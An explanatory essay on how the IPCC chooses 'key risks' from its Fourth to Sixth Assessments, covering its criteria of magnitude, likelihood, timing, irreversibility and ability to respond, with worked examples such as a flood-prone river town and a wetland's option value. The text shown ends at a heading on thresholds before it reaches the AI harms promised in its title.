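# How the IPCC decides which climate risks are "key" and which impacts are "severe", and what its criteria offer for judging AI harms

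## Why the IPCC has to single out some risks

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses published research on climate change for governments. From the harms in that research, it singles out "key risks", which could become severe and therefore bear on what counts as dangerous under the main climate treaty. Its published criteria for choosing them include how large and how likely the harm is, when it would arrive and how well people and ecosystems could respond. Lawmakers and companies now face a comparable task in separating the severe harms of artificial intelligence (AI) from the lesser ones, and the IPCC has more experience with this kind of judgment.

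### Who writes the assessments

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the United Nations Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988. Thousands of experts contribute to its assessments, which appear every five to seven years, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The IPCC* (2008). Its members are governments. Participation is voluntary and open to every member country of the United Nations or the WMO, according to E&E News's *The IPCC said humans cause climate change* (2026). Eos (2026) reported that the White House ordered the United States out of both the IPCC and the climate treaty in January 2026.

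The IPCC has three working groups, which cover climate science, impacts and adaptation, and mitigation, or cutting emissions (Carbon Brief, *Q&A*, 2026). Working Group II, which covers impacts, adaptation and vulnerability, handles key risks. Its volumes of the Fourth, Fifth and Sixth Assessments appeared in 2007, 2014 and 2022. The Sixth is still the latest. In December 2026, governments put off until March the question of when the Seventh will appear, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

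The IPCC's Bureau, its group of chairs and vice-chairs, selects the authors from people nominated by governments, observer organisations and the Bureau itself. The IPCC's *Preparing Reports* explains that outside experts comment on a first draft, and that experts and governments comment on a second. The authors have to consider every comment, and the IPCC publishes the comments with the replies.

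Governments endorse a report in the last step. Delegates go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line, in dialogue with the authors, until they agree on the wording. Governments only "accept" the long chapters underneath, which means they endorse each chapter as a comprehensive, objective and balanced view of its subject without discussing each line, according to an IPCC factsheet (2024). They agreed to the wording of the definition of key risks because it is in the summary of the Sixth Assessment, but most of the work of applying it is in the chapters and rests on the authors' judgment. Line-by-line approval is also partly diplomacy. *Governmental approval*, a scholarly chapter that draws on its author's observation of IPCC sessions from 2014 to 2022, traces how disputes over a scientific statement can turn into disputes between states.

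### A treaty that turns on the word "dangerous"

The need to single out some risks comes from the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992. Article 2 sets the goal of stabilizing greenhouse gas concentrations at a level low enough to avoid "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system", where "anthropogenic" means caused by people. The pace must let ecosystems adapt naturally, avoid threatening food production, and allow economic development to continue sustainably. Article 2 specifies no temperature, no greenhouse gas concentration and no test for deciding which interference is dangerous.

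*Climate Change 2007* (2007), the IPCC's Fourth Assessment, states that the determination of dangerous interference with the climate system "cannot be based on scientific arguments alone". In *Emergent Risks and Key Vulnerabilities*, a chapter of the Fifth Assessment, Oppenheimer, Campos and colleagues (2014) begin their answer to FAQ 19.1, on whether science can say how much warming is unacceptable, with the word "No".

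Oppenheimer and colleagues wrote that researchers can estimate how much money a country would lose if tropical cyclones grew stronger, or map the land that a coastal community would lose at each height of the sea. Whether the loss is acceptable depends on how that community values what it would lose. This is harder to judge when lives are at stake, and harder still when the harm falls on future generations. They applied the same reasoning to scientists' own opinions. Governments had by then recognised a "scientific view" that warming should stay below 2°C, and the chapter treats that view as one valuable perspective among several, because each country or community has to decide for itself what it considers dangerous.

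In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments undertook to hold warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. *Key Risks across Sectors and Regions* (O'Neill, van Aalst et al., 2022), a chapter of the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report, gives several reasons to keep identifying key risks despite this commitment. The effort to limit warming may fail, and then people will need to know what to prepare for. Knowledge of the risks at higher temperatures also shows the value of a lower limit, and governments still disagree over where below 2°C the limit should lie. Even modest warming can do severe harm where people are badly exposed or poorly prepared.

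The IPCC's reports should inform policy without prescribing it, so the IPCC cannot declare a given amount of warming dangerous. It also cannot pass on everything its authors have read. In 2007 they drew their list from what they called "a vast array of possible candidates". The IPCC therefore selects the risks that bear on Article 2 and gives reasons for the selection. The Sixth Assessment contains 127 of these risks.

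### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability, adaptation and risk

The IPCC's concept of risk has several parts, each illustrated below with an imaginary town on a river. The definitions follow the Working Group II volume's *Summary for Policymakers* (Pörtner, Roberts and colleagues, 2022).

A *hazard* is a possible physical event or trend that may cause harm. In the town, the hazard is a flood, when heavy rain sends the river over its banks. Slow changes such as sea level rise are also hazards.

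*Exposure* is the presence of people, livelihoods, ecosystems, buildings or other things of value in places where the hazard could harm them. Two thousand of the townspeople live on the flood plain, and the town's only clinic is there too.

*Vulnerability* is the propensity to suffer harm. It includes sensitivity to damage and a lack of capacity to cope or adapt. Two households on the same street may face the same metre of floodwater. A family with an upper floor, a car and insurance loses some furniture, while an elderly basement tenant who receives no warning may drown.

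*Adaptation* means adjusting to the actual or expected climate to reduce harm or benefit from opportunities. The town could build a levee, install a siren or ban new houses on the flood plain. Pörtner and colleagues found that levees and early warnings, used together, have reduced deaths from inland flooding.

*Risk* is the potential for adverse consequences when a hazard meets people or things that are exposed and vulnerable to it. In the town's case, a flood could kill people and ruin houses. The Sixth Assessment also counts risks that arise from people's responses to climate change. If the town's levee pushes floodwater onto a village downstream, the town's adaptation has created a new risk for the village.

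Risk also has a common formula, which Oppenheimer and colleagues give as

Risk = (probability of events or trends) × consequences.

Suppose a great flood has a 1 in 100 chance of coming in any year and would destroy 200 houses. Multiplying the probability by the damage gives an expected loss of two houses a year. A small flood with a 1 in 2 chance of coming that destroys four houses gives the same result. Few townspeople would treat the two alike, because the great flood could end the town, while the small one is a recurring expense. The formula leaves out whether a loss is permanent, how soon it comes and who bears it, and the IPCC's criteria for key risks cover such matters.

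### Why a large hazard is not enough

Oppenheimer and colleagues wrote that the magnitude of a hazard cannot determine a key risk by itself, because the consequences also depend on how vulnerable the exposed society or ecosystem is. They therefore rejected the simpler approach of ranking climate risks by the size of the hazard, such as the hottest heatwave, the highest sea or the heaviest rain. A flood twice as large as the town's is a large hazard but a small risk if it runs through an empty gorge whose plants and animals recover within a season. Similarly, a frail population's vulnerability to floods is not key if no flood can reach it, because a key vulnerability requires exposure.

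The Fifth Assessment calls a risk key because of "high hazard or high vulnerability" of the societies exposed, or both. A violent enough flood can thus produce a key risk even in a well-prepared town. The phrase can mislead, though, because even a violent flood produces no key risk unless a town, or something else of value, is in its path.

How much harm a climate hazard does depends a good deal on vulnerability. Pörtner and colleagues report that between 2010 and 2020, the death rate from floods, droughts and storms was 15 times as high in highly vulnerable regions as in regions of very low vulnerability. They also concluded that climate risks up to 2040 depend more on changes in vulnerability and exposure than on which path emissions take. This is partly because much of the near-term hazard will occur under any emissions scenario, while a town can still decide whether to build on its flood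 plain.

### "Key", "severe" and "potentially"

O'Neill and colleagues define a *key risk* as one that is potentially severe and therefore especially relevant to interpreting dangerous interference. The Fifth Assessment also uses two related terms. A *key vulnerability* is one that could combine with a hazardous event or trend to produce a key risk. For example, the basement tenant's lack of warning could combine with the flood. A *key impact* is the severe consequence itself, such as the drownings, rather than the chance that it will happen.

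The definition then depends on what counts as *severe*, and the IPCC has no single threshold for that. O'Neill and colleagues treat severity as a judgment that depends on the context and that IPCC authors make by applying the criteria. A loss of farmland, for example, has to be measured differently from an outbreak of disease. Without the criteria the definition would be circular, because "key" would depend on "severe" and "severe" on "dangerous". The criteria (whose list changed between 2007 and 2022) give authors something to examine at each step, but values still affect the judgment, most of all when authors decide how much the thing at risk matters.

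The word *potentially* means that a key risk need not be severe yet. Some key risks may already amount to dangerous interference, but more often a risk is tolerable today and would become severe only if conditions changed during this century, the period that the Sixth Assessment considers. In the river town, a flood now fills some cellars. In fifty years, with heavier rain, another thousand people on the flood plain and a neglected levee, the same kind of flood could drown many people. The risk is key now because that combination is possible. O'Neill and colleagues stress that such conditions "may or may not occur", so calling a risk key does not predict that it will become severe. They also found, with high confidence, that low-lying coastal communities in the tropics and polar regions are already suffering severe impacts.

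### Confidence, warming levels and Reasons for Concern

When the IPCC assigns "high confidence" to a statement, it is rating how well the evidence and expert agreement support it, on a five-point scale from very low to very high. A separate scale expresses probability, with "likely" meaning at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. Confidence describes the support for a finding, not the size of the harm. For example, O'Neill and colleagues have only low confidence that strong warming, together with high vulnerability or little adaptation, would make the risk of armed conflict severe, but that rating does not imply that such conflict would be minor.

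Their findings also refer to low, medium and high warming, levels that come from computer scenarios called Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs). Each pathway is numbered by the extra heating, in watts per square metre, that it would produce by 2100.

| Warming level | Scenarios | Warming in 2081–2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | RCP2.6 or lower | 0.9–2.3°C for RCP2.6 |
| Medium | Between RCP2.6 and RCP8.5 | 1.8–3.6°C |
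| High | RCP8.5 or higher | 3.0–6.2°C for RCP8.5 |

The ranges overlap because climate models give different estimates of how much warming a given scenario would cause. The Sixth Assessment measures warming from the 1850–1900 average, and by 2011–2020 the world had warmed by 1.09°C. The Fifth often measured from 1986–2005, which was already 0.61°C warmer, so those figures are lower than they would be if measured from 1850–1900.

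In April 2026, van Vuuren and colleagues described a new set of scenarios for the next round of climate modelling in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (2026). They judged that the emissions behind RCP8.5, the top scenario until then, "have become implausible" (quoted in Eos' *Why the IPCC Seems Poised to Eliminate Its Most Extreme Emissions Scenario*, 2026). The highest new scenario has lower emissions, but warming could still pass 4°C by 2100, well inside the "high" range, because the климate's response remains uncertain, according to the World Climate Research Programme's *CMIP7 scenarios explainer* (2026). A finding that some risk becomes severe under high warming is therefore still meaningful, though such warming now looks less probable.

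The IPCC has an older and broader way of sorting the same harms. In the Third Assessment of 2001 its authors introduced five *Reasons for Concern*, global categories that they rate from undetectable to very high risk as warming rises:

- unique and threatened systems, such as coral reefs and the Arctic with its Indigenous Peoples;
- extreme weather events, such as heatwaves and coastal floods;
- the distribution of impacts, where harm falls disproportionately on particular groups;
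- global aggregate impacts, which a single worldwide measure can add up, such as money, lives or species lost;
- large-scale singular events, which are abrupt and sometimes irreversible, such as the disintegration of an ice sheet.

One key risk can fall under several of the IPCC's five "reasons for concern". Oppenheimer and colleagues assigned inland flooding in large cities to two, extreme weather and the distribution of impacts. They listed all five for the danger that storm surges and rising seas pose to small islands and low coasts.

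## How the list of criteria changed from 2007 to 2022

The Reasons for Concern sort climate harms by kind. IPCC authors also needed criteria for picking out the individual harms that most deserve policymakers' attention. They published a list in the Fourth Assessment and revised it in the Fifth and Sixth.

*Criteria for selecting 'key' vulnerabilities* (2007), a section of the IPCC's Fourth Assessment, lists seven criteria taken from the research literature. An impact was more likely to count as key if it was large, likely, early or sudden, lasting or irreversible, or very unevenly distributed across groups. It was also more likely to count if people had little chance of adapting or if the system at risk mattered a great deal to people. The IPCC treated magnitude, timing and persistence as largely factual, but considered that judging importance, fairness in the distribution of impacts and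 the likely success of adaptation also involved values. It noted that even the choice of factual criteria has a normative component.

The table compares these seven criteria with the lists that Oppenheimer and colleagues used in the Fifth Assessment and O'Neill and colleagues used in the Sixth. A dash means the list has no such criterion.

| Aspect | Fourth (2007), key vulnerabilities | Fifth (2014), key vulnerabilities | Fifth (2014), key risks | Sixth (2022), key risks |
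|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the harm | Magnitude | – | Magnitude | Magnitude |
| Probability | Likelihood, and confidence in the estimate | – | Probability, combined with timing | Likelihood |
| Timing | Timing | – | Combined with probability | Temporal characteristics |
| Permanence | Persistence and reversibility | Persistent vulnerability and irreversible consequences | Irreversibility, and persistence of the conditions behind the risk | Irreversibility under magnitude; persistence under temporal characteristics |
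| Ability to respond | Potential for adaptation | Limited ability to cope and adapt | Limited ability to reduce the hazard or the vulnerability | Ability to respond |
| Importance | Importance of the system at risk | Importance of the vulnerable system | – | Set apart from the four criteria |
| Distribution | Distribution of impacts and vulnerabilities | – | One measure of magnitude | – |
| Exposure | – | Exposure to climate hazards | – | – |
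| Interacting systems | – | Susceptibility to cumulative pressures | – | Cascading effects, under magnitude |
| Thresholds | – | Part of persistence | – | Part of magnitude |

Authors judging a risk for the Fifth Assessment used the criteria in both of its columns, the five for vulnerabilities and the four for key risks, because vulnerability is one component of risk.

### From vulnerabilities to risks

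In 2012, between the Fourth and Fifth Assessments, the IPCC published a special report on extreme events and disasters. According to Oppenheimer and colleagues, it emphasised that social and economic conditions help determine whether an extreme event ends in disaster. If those conditions are bad enough, even an event that is not extreme can have extreme consequences.

The Fourth Assessment's list fit this idea poorly. It was meant for finding key *vulnerabilities*, yet five of its seven criteria were about *impacts*, including their size and timing. Oppenheimer and colleagues found that the Reasons for Concern didn't clearly separate impacts from vulnerability either. They also objected that these treated risk only as a function of global temperature, had no time dimension and took too little account of how societies change.

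They therefore separated hazard, exposure and vulnerability, and built their chapter around key risks, a term the Third and Fourth Assessments had used only sparingly. The five criteria for key vulnerabilities describe the people or ecosystems that could be harmed. Authors ask whether a hazard could reach them, how much they matter, whether they can cope and adapt, and whether their weaknesses will persist. The fifth criterion covers conditions that leave a society less able to bear a further shock, such as violent conflict or dependence on tightly linked power and transport networks. The four criteria for key risks add the hazard and its consequences.

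In the chapter's example of extreme heat, the hazard is more frequent and more intense heat. One key vulnerability is the growing urban population of elderly people, young children, expectant mothers and the chronically ill. Another is that local health and emergency services cannot adapt to the new level of risk. The hazard and these vulnerabilities together produce the key risk of more death and illness in hot periods. Oppenheimer and colleagues added an *emergent risk*, their term for a risk that arises when parts of a complex system interact. Here, regional warming, the extra heat of cities, air pollution and an ageing population could combine to overload health services.

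They also suggested that authors first check for exposure, then examine how susceptible the exposed system is and whether the consequences could be severe. Next, authors would consider the system's importance and its ability to cope and adapt, and finally whether the consequences would be irreversible and the vulnerable conditions persistent. Oppenheimer and colleagues thought this approach easier to use in managing risks. It gives a government more places to intervene, since a city can open cooling centres even if it can do little about the temperature.

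Using two lists caused some repetition in the Fifth Assessment. Permanence and the ability to respond appear in both, and the chapter refers readers back from the second list to the first. The Fourth Assessment's criterion on responses had covered only adaptation, while the one in the second list also covered societies' ability to reduce the hazard itself, for example by cutting emissions.

### How the Fifth Assessment arrived at eight key risks

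In *Understanding and responding to danger from climate change* (2016), Mach, Mastrandrea and two colleagues describe how authors applied the criteria across the Working Group II volume. All four were among the volume's editors, so they took part in the process they describe.

Before the Fifth Assessment, the IPCC had assessed such risks mainly at the global level. For the Fifth, teams writing about individual sectors and regions applied the shared criteria to the literature in their own fields. Oppenheimer and colleagues, who wrote the synthesis chapter, asked each team which key risks concerned it most. Mach and colleagues count 142 key risks in the whole volume. Twenty-six regional ones went into the Summary for Policymakers and 14 sectoral ones into the longer Technical Summary.

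The synthesis team consolidated what it received into eight:

- death, injury and lost livelihoods on low coasts and small islands, from storm surges, flooding and rising seas;
- ill-health and disrupted livelihoods in large cities, from inland flooding;
- breakdown of infrastructure and critical services, such as electricity and water supply, in extreme weather;
- death and illness during extreme heat;
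- food insecurity and the breakdown of food systems;
- loss of rural livelihoods and income, from water shortage and lower farm productivity;
- loss of marine and coastal ecosystems and of what they provide for coastal livelihoods;
- loss of land and inland water ecosystems and of what they provide for livelihoods.

Oppenheimer and colleagues had high confidence that the eight represented the range of risks they had received. But they wrote that the list was "neither unique nor exhaustive" and that other authors might have had other preferences.

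The chapter teams also rated how serious each key risk was, from very low to very high, for the present, for 2030–2040, and for 2080–2100 with warming of 2°C or 4°C above pre-industrial levels. They gave each case two ratings, one assuming that adaptation continues as it is and one assuming a high level of adaptation. Mach and colleagues later converted the ratings of 97 key risks into numbers from 0 to 5, where 0.5 stands for very low and 4.5 for very high. They left out the many risks assessed for individual cities and one risk that had no end-of-century ratings. The averages were as follows.

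| | Present | 2030–2040 | 2080–2100 at 2°C | 2080–2100 at 4°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation as it is now | 2.1 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| High adaptation | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 3.4 |

On these figures, a 4°C world that adapts as well as it can is about as risky as a 2°C world that adapts only as much as it does now. The figures are less reliable than they look. The 97 risks include 18 from coastal and marine systems but only one from the chapter on food production, so the averages partly reflect how finely each team divided its subject. Mach and colleagues also warn that ratings from different sectors and regions are not necessarily comparable. For example, one team might have to rate the near-certain loss of a few coral reefs, and another a small drop in crop yields over a vast area. Some teams may also have reached the top of the scale too early, since a risk already rated very high at 2°C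 could not be rated any higher at 4°C.

Gaps in research also affected the list, so a risk may be missing because it hasn't been studied enough. Mach and colleagues report that authors could not name some highly relevant impacts as key risks with medium or high confidence because there was too little evidence. They mention regions with few observations or models of effects on biodiversity, migration or even crop yields.

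In 2007, likelihood and confidence together made up one criterion. The Fifth Assessment instead attached a confidence level to the final judgment that a risk was key. "High confidence" then meant that the risk met several criteria and that several lines of robust evidence supported this. The hazard itself did not have to be likely.

Mach and colleagues also give a one-sentence version of the criteria, much shorter than the chapter's. It lists large magnitude or high probability, the importance of the affected systems, timing or irreversibility, persistent vulnerability or exposure, and limited potential to reduce the risk through adaptation or mitigation. It omits the criterion about cumulative pressures and changes the role of exposure. In the chapter, a vulnerability cannot be key without exposure, while in the short version persistent exposure is one of several things that can make a risk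 key.

The short version also omits a qualification about probability. Oppenheimer and colleagues specified a high probability that the hazard would strike people or ecosystems that were highly susceptible and had little capacity to cope, so that the consequences could be severe. Read literally, "large magnitude or high probability" would include an impact that is almost certain but trivial, and only the definition of a key risk as potentially severe excludes it.

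### What the Sixth Assessment rearranged

Some of the same people worked on the Sixth Assessment's list. Brian O'Neill, a lead author of the Fifth Assessment's synthesis chapter, coordinated the Sixth's with two colleagues. Rachel Warren was an author of both chapters, and Michael Oppenheimer returned as a review editor. O'Neill and colleagues kept the concept of a key risk and present their criteria as a refinement of the earlier ones.

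They merged the two lists into one list of four criteria. Exposure and vulnerability no longer had their own entries, but authors still had to consider both because they were looking for the combinations of hazard, exposure and vulnerability that could make a risk severe. Timing, which the Fifth Assessment had combined with probability, became a separate criterion again. The ability to respond now covered reducing the hazard, reducing exposure or vulnerability, and coping with the consequences. Importance became an overarching factor, which the authors did not judge themselves because people value things differently.

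Three considerations moved under the criterion of magnitude: irreversibility, thresholds beyond which an impact grows sharply, and effects that cascade into other systems. O'Neill and colleagues wrote that these can contribute to a judgment of magnitude, although they are hard to capture and depend heavily on context.

The 2022 list demoted irreversibility, at least on paper, by making it part of magnitude. For example, the extinction of a little-known beetle that lives on one mountain is a loss of small magnitude, but it clearly meets the 2007 criterion of irreversibility. Under the 2022 list, an author has to argue that the loss is larger because it is permanent. The change also matters if someone counts criteria, which a reader might be tempted to do because O'Neill and colleagues give a general rule that meeting more criteria means a higher risk. A vast and permanent loss met two criteria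 in 2007, but those two features now fall under one criterion.

The change did clear up a confusion, however. The Fifth Assessment had put lasting conditions, such as chronic poverty, in the same criterion as irreversible consequences, such as the loss of a reef. Either can occur without the other. Chronic poverty may expose a village to repeated droughts that it survives, while a single heatwave may kill a reef for good. In the Sixth Assessment, the poverty belongs under temporal characteristics and the loss of the reef under magnitude.

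Cascading effects are only loosely related to the Fifth Assessment's criterion on cumulative pressures. That criterion concerned societies already under strain, which one more shock could push into crisis, whereas O'Neill and colleagues asked how far harm might spread to other sectors, groups or distant places. A country at war that is hit by drought might score high on the older criterion even if none of the damage crosses its borders.

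### What became of distribution

Distribution is the only 2007 criterion that doesn't have its own entry in any of the later lists. The IPCC had reasoned that impacts that differ greatly between regions, income groups, sexes or ages raise questions of fairness, and so are more likely to be considered key. If one flood destroys forty houses scattered across a city and another destroys forty similar houses in its poorest district, the 2007 criterion gives an author a reason to treat the second flood as more serious.

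In the Fifth Assessment, distribution became one of several measures of magnitude, along with deaths, illness, economic loss and cultural loss. But Oppenheimer and colleagues still linked seven of their eight key risks to the Reason for Concern about the distribution of impacts. The exception was the loss of marine and coastal ecosystems, and even for that risk they singled out fishing communities in the tropics and the Arctic.

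O'Neill and colleagues left distribution out of their criteria but allowed a key risk to apply to part of a system. Their example was the poorest part of a population, which climate change often affects much more severely than the rest. In the second flood, an author could assess the poor district separately and might find that it had lost most of its housing. This works well if the author thinks to look at the district. An author who assesses only the city as a whole will count forty lost houses in either flood, and none of the four criteria covers who lived in them.

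In the Sixth Assessment, O'Neill and colleagues still considered inequality as part of risks to living standards, and they found that key risks are particularly large for low-income populations. But by 2022 the working criteria no longer included importance or distribution, two considerations that the Fourth Assessment had linked to values.

### Plans for the Seventh Assessment

The list may change again. In December 2024, 74 experts and Working Group II officials met in Kuala Lumpur to draft an outline of the next Working Group II volume. The IPCC's *Chapter Outlines of the Working Group Contribution* (2025), a background document on that draft, notes that the new authors may wish to consider updating the Sixth Assessment's definition of key risks. It also calls for them to explore surprises, including worst-case outcomes.

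On 1 March 2025 the IPCC announced that its members had agreed on the outlines for all three working groups. The agreed *Chapter Outlines of the Working Group II Contribution* (2025) places key risks in Chapter 2, on vulnerabilities, impacts and risks, along with the Reasons for Concern. All fourteen regional and thematic chapters must also address key risks. The outline contains no criteria for choosing key risks, so the authors will have to set them.

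In the draft, Chapter 2 had a separate item on reversible and irreversible impacts and risks. In the agreed version, the item on key risks includes reversible and irreversible risks, along with complex, compound, cascading and residual risks (those that remain after adaptation). It no longer includes *overshoot*, in which warming passes a limit for a time and then falls back. Each of the fourteen regional and thematic chapters has a separate item on distribution, which includes human rights, equity, gender, disability and justice between generations. This guarantees that distribution gets some attention, but it does not make uneven harm a reason for calling a risk key.

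Authors from all three working groups began work in Paris in December 2025, according to the IPCC's *Second Lead Author Meeting of the Working Group I contribution*. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists four timetables that governments were considering in October 2026, under which the Working Group II volume would come out between July 2028 and April 2029. Governments have not chosen a timetable, but in December they agreed on a budget that lets the work continue through 2027, Carbon Brief reported.

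## Magnitude, irreversibility, thresholds and cascading effects

Magnitude is the broadest of the four criteria on the 2022 list, because it also covers irreversibility, thresholds and cascading effects. In the Fifth Assessment, Oppenheimer and colleagues treated a risk as key if its harmful consequences "have a large magnitude", measured by metrics such as deaths or economic loss. In the Sixth, O'Neill and colleagues defined magnitude as the degree to which a risk would affect particular dimensions of a system, "should the risk materialise". Magnitude is therefore separate from likelihood. For example, the failure of a large dam above a city has a high magnitude even if engineers think it very unlikely.

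### What magnitude consists of

O'Neill and colleagues name three components of magnitude: the size of the system, how much of it the harm reaches, and how badly the harm affects those parts. An author assessing magnitude also has to choose what to measure.

Suppose two farming regions of a million people each lose 10% of their food to drought. In the first, everyone loses a tenth of their food. In the second, 100,000 people lose all of theirs and the rest lose none. People in the first region eat less, while the 100,000 in the second starve. An author who reports only the 10% loss leaves out the difference that matters most.

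The choice of metric can change the result just as much. O'Neill and colleagues mention that authors could measure risks to food security by food consumption, access or price. If the price of maize doubles, people in a rich city may eat as much as before while people in a poor district skip meals, so the same price rise can affect consumption differently. Measuring damage in money has a similar weakness. A storm that wrecks one villa worth $2 million does as much damage in dollars as a storm that wrecks 200 huts worth $10,000 each, but it leaves one family homeless instead of 200.

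Some losses have no good metric, and an assessment that required one would have to leave them out. For example, changes in ice and weather have already disrupted traditional hunting and fishing on Arctic coasts. O'Neill and colleagues say losses of Indigenous knowledge, tradition and well-being are difficult to measure, but they consider the risk already severe in some regions, with limited evidence and medium agreement.

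Whatever the metric, the magnitude of a climate risk includes only the harm that climate change adds. In its guidelines for the Sixth Assessment, the IPCC told author teams to assess the change in risk due to climate change, not the absolute level. Diarrhoea killed about 1.5 million people in 2019, for example, but only the additional deaths caused by warming count.

### Totals and shares

The size of a harm can mean its total or its share of the system, and these two measures can rank the same harms in opposite orders. For example, rising seas might make all the land uninhabitable in an island state with 10,000 people on 25 square kilometres of low coral islands. Twenty people would drown in storms as the sea rose, and everyone else would move abroad for good. Over the same period, worsening floods and heat might kill an extra 4,000 people in a country of 200 million, which would keep all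 its land.

| | Island state | Large country |
|---|---|---|
| Extra deaths | 20 | 4,000 |
| Extra deaths per 10,000 people | 20 | 0.2 |
| Share of land lost | 100% | 0% |
| People who have to emigrate | 9,980 | 0 |

The large country has 200 times as many deaths as the island, but the island's death rate is 100 times as high and its land loss is far greater.

There is a good argument for using totals. A person's death is no worse because the person came from a small country. Shares also depend on where the boundaries are drawn. If the large country were divided into 20,000 districts of 10,000 people, a few may well have lost 20 people each, as the island did, but nobody would call each of those losses a national catastrophe.

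The argument for shares is that a society can lose things that a count of its members leaves out. The survivors in the large country still have their hospitals, courts, schools and neighbours, and a government that can tax 200 million people to help the bereaved. The islanders have lost their state and the only place where their way of life was the ordinary one. O'Neill and colleagues report that the world has lost about 28,000 square kilometres of land since the 1980s to coastal hazards and human interference, such as building on the shore. The island state's area is less than a thousandth of that, so its loss would barely change a global count of land.

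The IPCC allowed author teams to use global numerical thresholds but warned them against implying that a local risk is not "key" because it affects few people. It told them to specify "severe risks to whom", and connected this with justice and with avoiding westernised value judgments.

The IPCC's health figures for 2019 show why authors need both the number of deaths and the death rate. In the World Health Organization's African region, diarrhoea killed about 185,000 children under the age of one, or 12% of all the people who died of it worldwide. Their death rate was 53 per 10,000, against 2 per 10,000 for the world population. Most of the deaths happened elsewhere or at other ages, but these infants were in far greater danger than almost anyone else, so even a small proportional increase in their death rate would kill many of them.

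### What makes a loss irreversible

The two assessments describe irreversibility differently. O'Neill and colleagues define it by time, and say that consequences that are irreversible "at least over long time scales" pose a higher risk than temporary ones. Their example is a change in a location's ecosystem that may not reverse within decades or a century. Oppenheimer and colleagues equate irreversibility with being unable to replace a system or compensate for its loss.

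Together, these give a usable definition. A loss is irreversible over a given period if neither natural recovery nor any feasible repair or substitute would make up for it within that period. The definition requires specifying both the period and what would count as making up for the loss. Three situations are easy to confuse here.

In the first, nothing can undo the physical change. Extinction is the clearest case, because no natural process brings back a species once its last members have died. According to O'Neill and colleagues, the risk of losing biodiversity is roughly three times as high on islands and in the places richest in species, because many of the species there live nowhere else and go extinct if they disappear locally.

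In the second, recovery is possible but too slow to help anyone making plans now. Oppenheimer and colleagues mention the loss of an ice sheet, which would cause irreversible sea level rise. An ice sheet could in principle grow back, but only over many thousands of years of snowfall in a colder climate. A port authority that plans fifty years ahead has to treat the higher sea level as permanent.

The third depends on whether anything can replace what people lost. O'Neill and colleagues cite a projection that 2°C of warming would put a hundred airports below mean sea level by 2100. The sites would be lost for as far ahead as anyone could plan, but travellers would lose little if governments built new airports on higher ground. An ancestral burial ground on the same shore could not be replaced inland. Ecosystems can often be partly replaced. Oppenheimer and colleagues cite an analysis of 89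 restoration studies, which found that restoration raised biodiversity by 44% and ecosystem services by 25%, but left services below those of intact ecosystems.

Whether the loss of a coral reef can be made up depends on which part of the loss is being assessed. The reef brings in tourists, and Oppenheimer and colleagues put the possible loss to the Australian economy at 5.4 billion Australian dollars. A government could replace that income from other sources, and some of the reef's protection of the shore by building breakwaters, but it could not replace a species of fish that lived only on that reef.

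Irreversibility has more influence in the Sixth Assessment than its listing under magnitude suggests. The IPCC emphasised irreversibility and the limits of adaptation when it decided at what temperature risk becomes "very high" in its diagrams of risk against warming.

### Why permanence may count beyond size

Permanent losses are serious partly because they accumulate. Two years under salt water would deprive a farmer of two harvests, but if the field were permanently submerged, every future harvest would be lost. A careful estimate of magnitude would already include those harvests, so counting permanence separately would add nothing to it.

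Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, gave a reason to consider irreversibility as well as size. They considered land that someone could develop now or preserve for the time being, when development is irreversible and the future benefits of preservation are uncertain. If people expect to learn more about those benefits, preserving the land has extra value because they can still act on what they learn. Economists call this *quasi-option value*, or often just option value.

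For example, a town might be deciding whether to drain a wetland for farming. The drained land would earn $10 million in each of two periods. If left alone, the wetland is worth $6 million in the first period. In the second, it is worth $24 million if it proves essential for the town's drinking water and nothing if it doesn't. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the average is $12 million. For simplicity, the town does not discount the future and judges each choice by its average result.

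| Choice | First period | Second period (average) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain now | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Keep the wetland, learn nothing | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Keep the wetland, learn its value, then choose | 6 | 17 | 23 |

If the town compares only the first two rows, it drains the wetland. But by the second period hydrologists will know what the wetland is worth. The town can then keep it if it is worth 24, or drain it and earn 10 if it is worth nothing. The average of 24 and 10 is 17, which brings the total value of waiting to 23, more than the value of draining now. The option to choose later is worth 5, the difference between 23 and 18.

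Now suppose the town could turn farmland back into wetland instantly and at no cost. It would drain now, earn 10, and restore the wetland later if that proved worthwhile, for a total of 27. It would have no reason to wait, even though the uncertainty is as large as before. The argument for waiting therefore depends on draining being irreversible and on the town learning something useful by waiting, not on the town being averse to risk.

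The argument has limits. If nobody will learn anything before the second period, the premium is zero. Waiting can also give up too much income. If the drained land earned 14 in the first period instead of 10, draining now would bring in 24, more than waiting would. Precautions can be irreversible too, since a town that builds a concrete sea wall cannot get its money back if the sea rises less than feared. Option value justifies giving extra weight only to permanent losses whose value people do not yet understand, such as the loss of a reef whose species biologists have barely studied.

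### Every death is irreversible

If irreversible simply meant that something never comes back, the criterion would be almost useless for choosing between risks. Every death is irreversible, including each of the 47,460 heat deaths the IPCC listed for 2019, so nearly all risks to human life would meet the criterion, whether they threatened one person or a whole civilisation.

The two assessments mostly avoid this by applying irreversibility to systems, such as an ecosystem or a fishing community. When a flood kills twenty people in a town, the survivors grieve, but the town remains and may recover within a few years. If the twenty were the last speakers of a language, the language is gone as well. The deaths count in both cases, but in the second the irreversibility criterion also counts the loss of the language, which was larger than any one of its speakers.

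This answer only works if authors say which system they mean. The death of one reef is a local event among the world's reefs, which may continue without it, but it may be an irreversible loss for the villagers who fish there and can reach no other reef by canoe. Authors can make either judgment. However, the statement "the loss of reefs is irreversible" doesn't specify how many reefs, for how long, or for whom.

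### Thresholds, and whether reefs have crossed one

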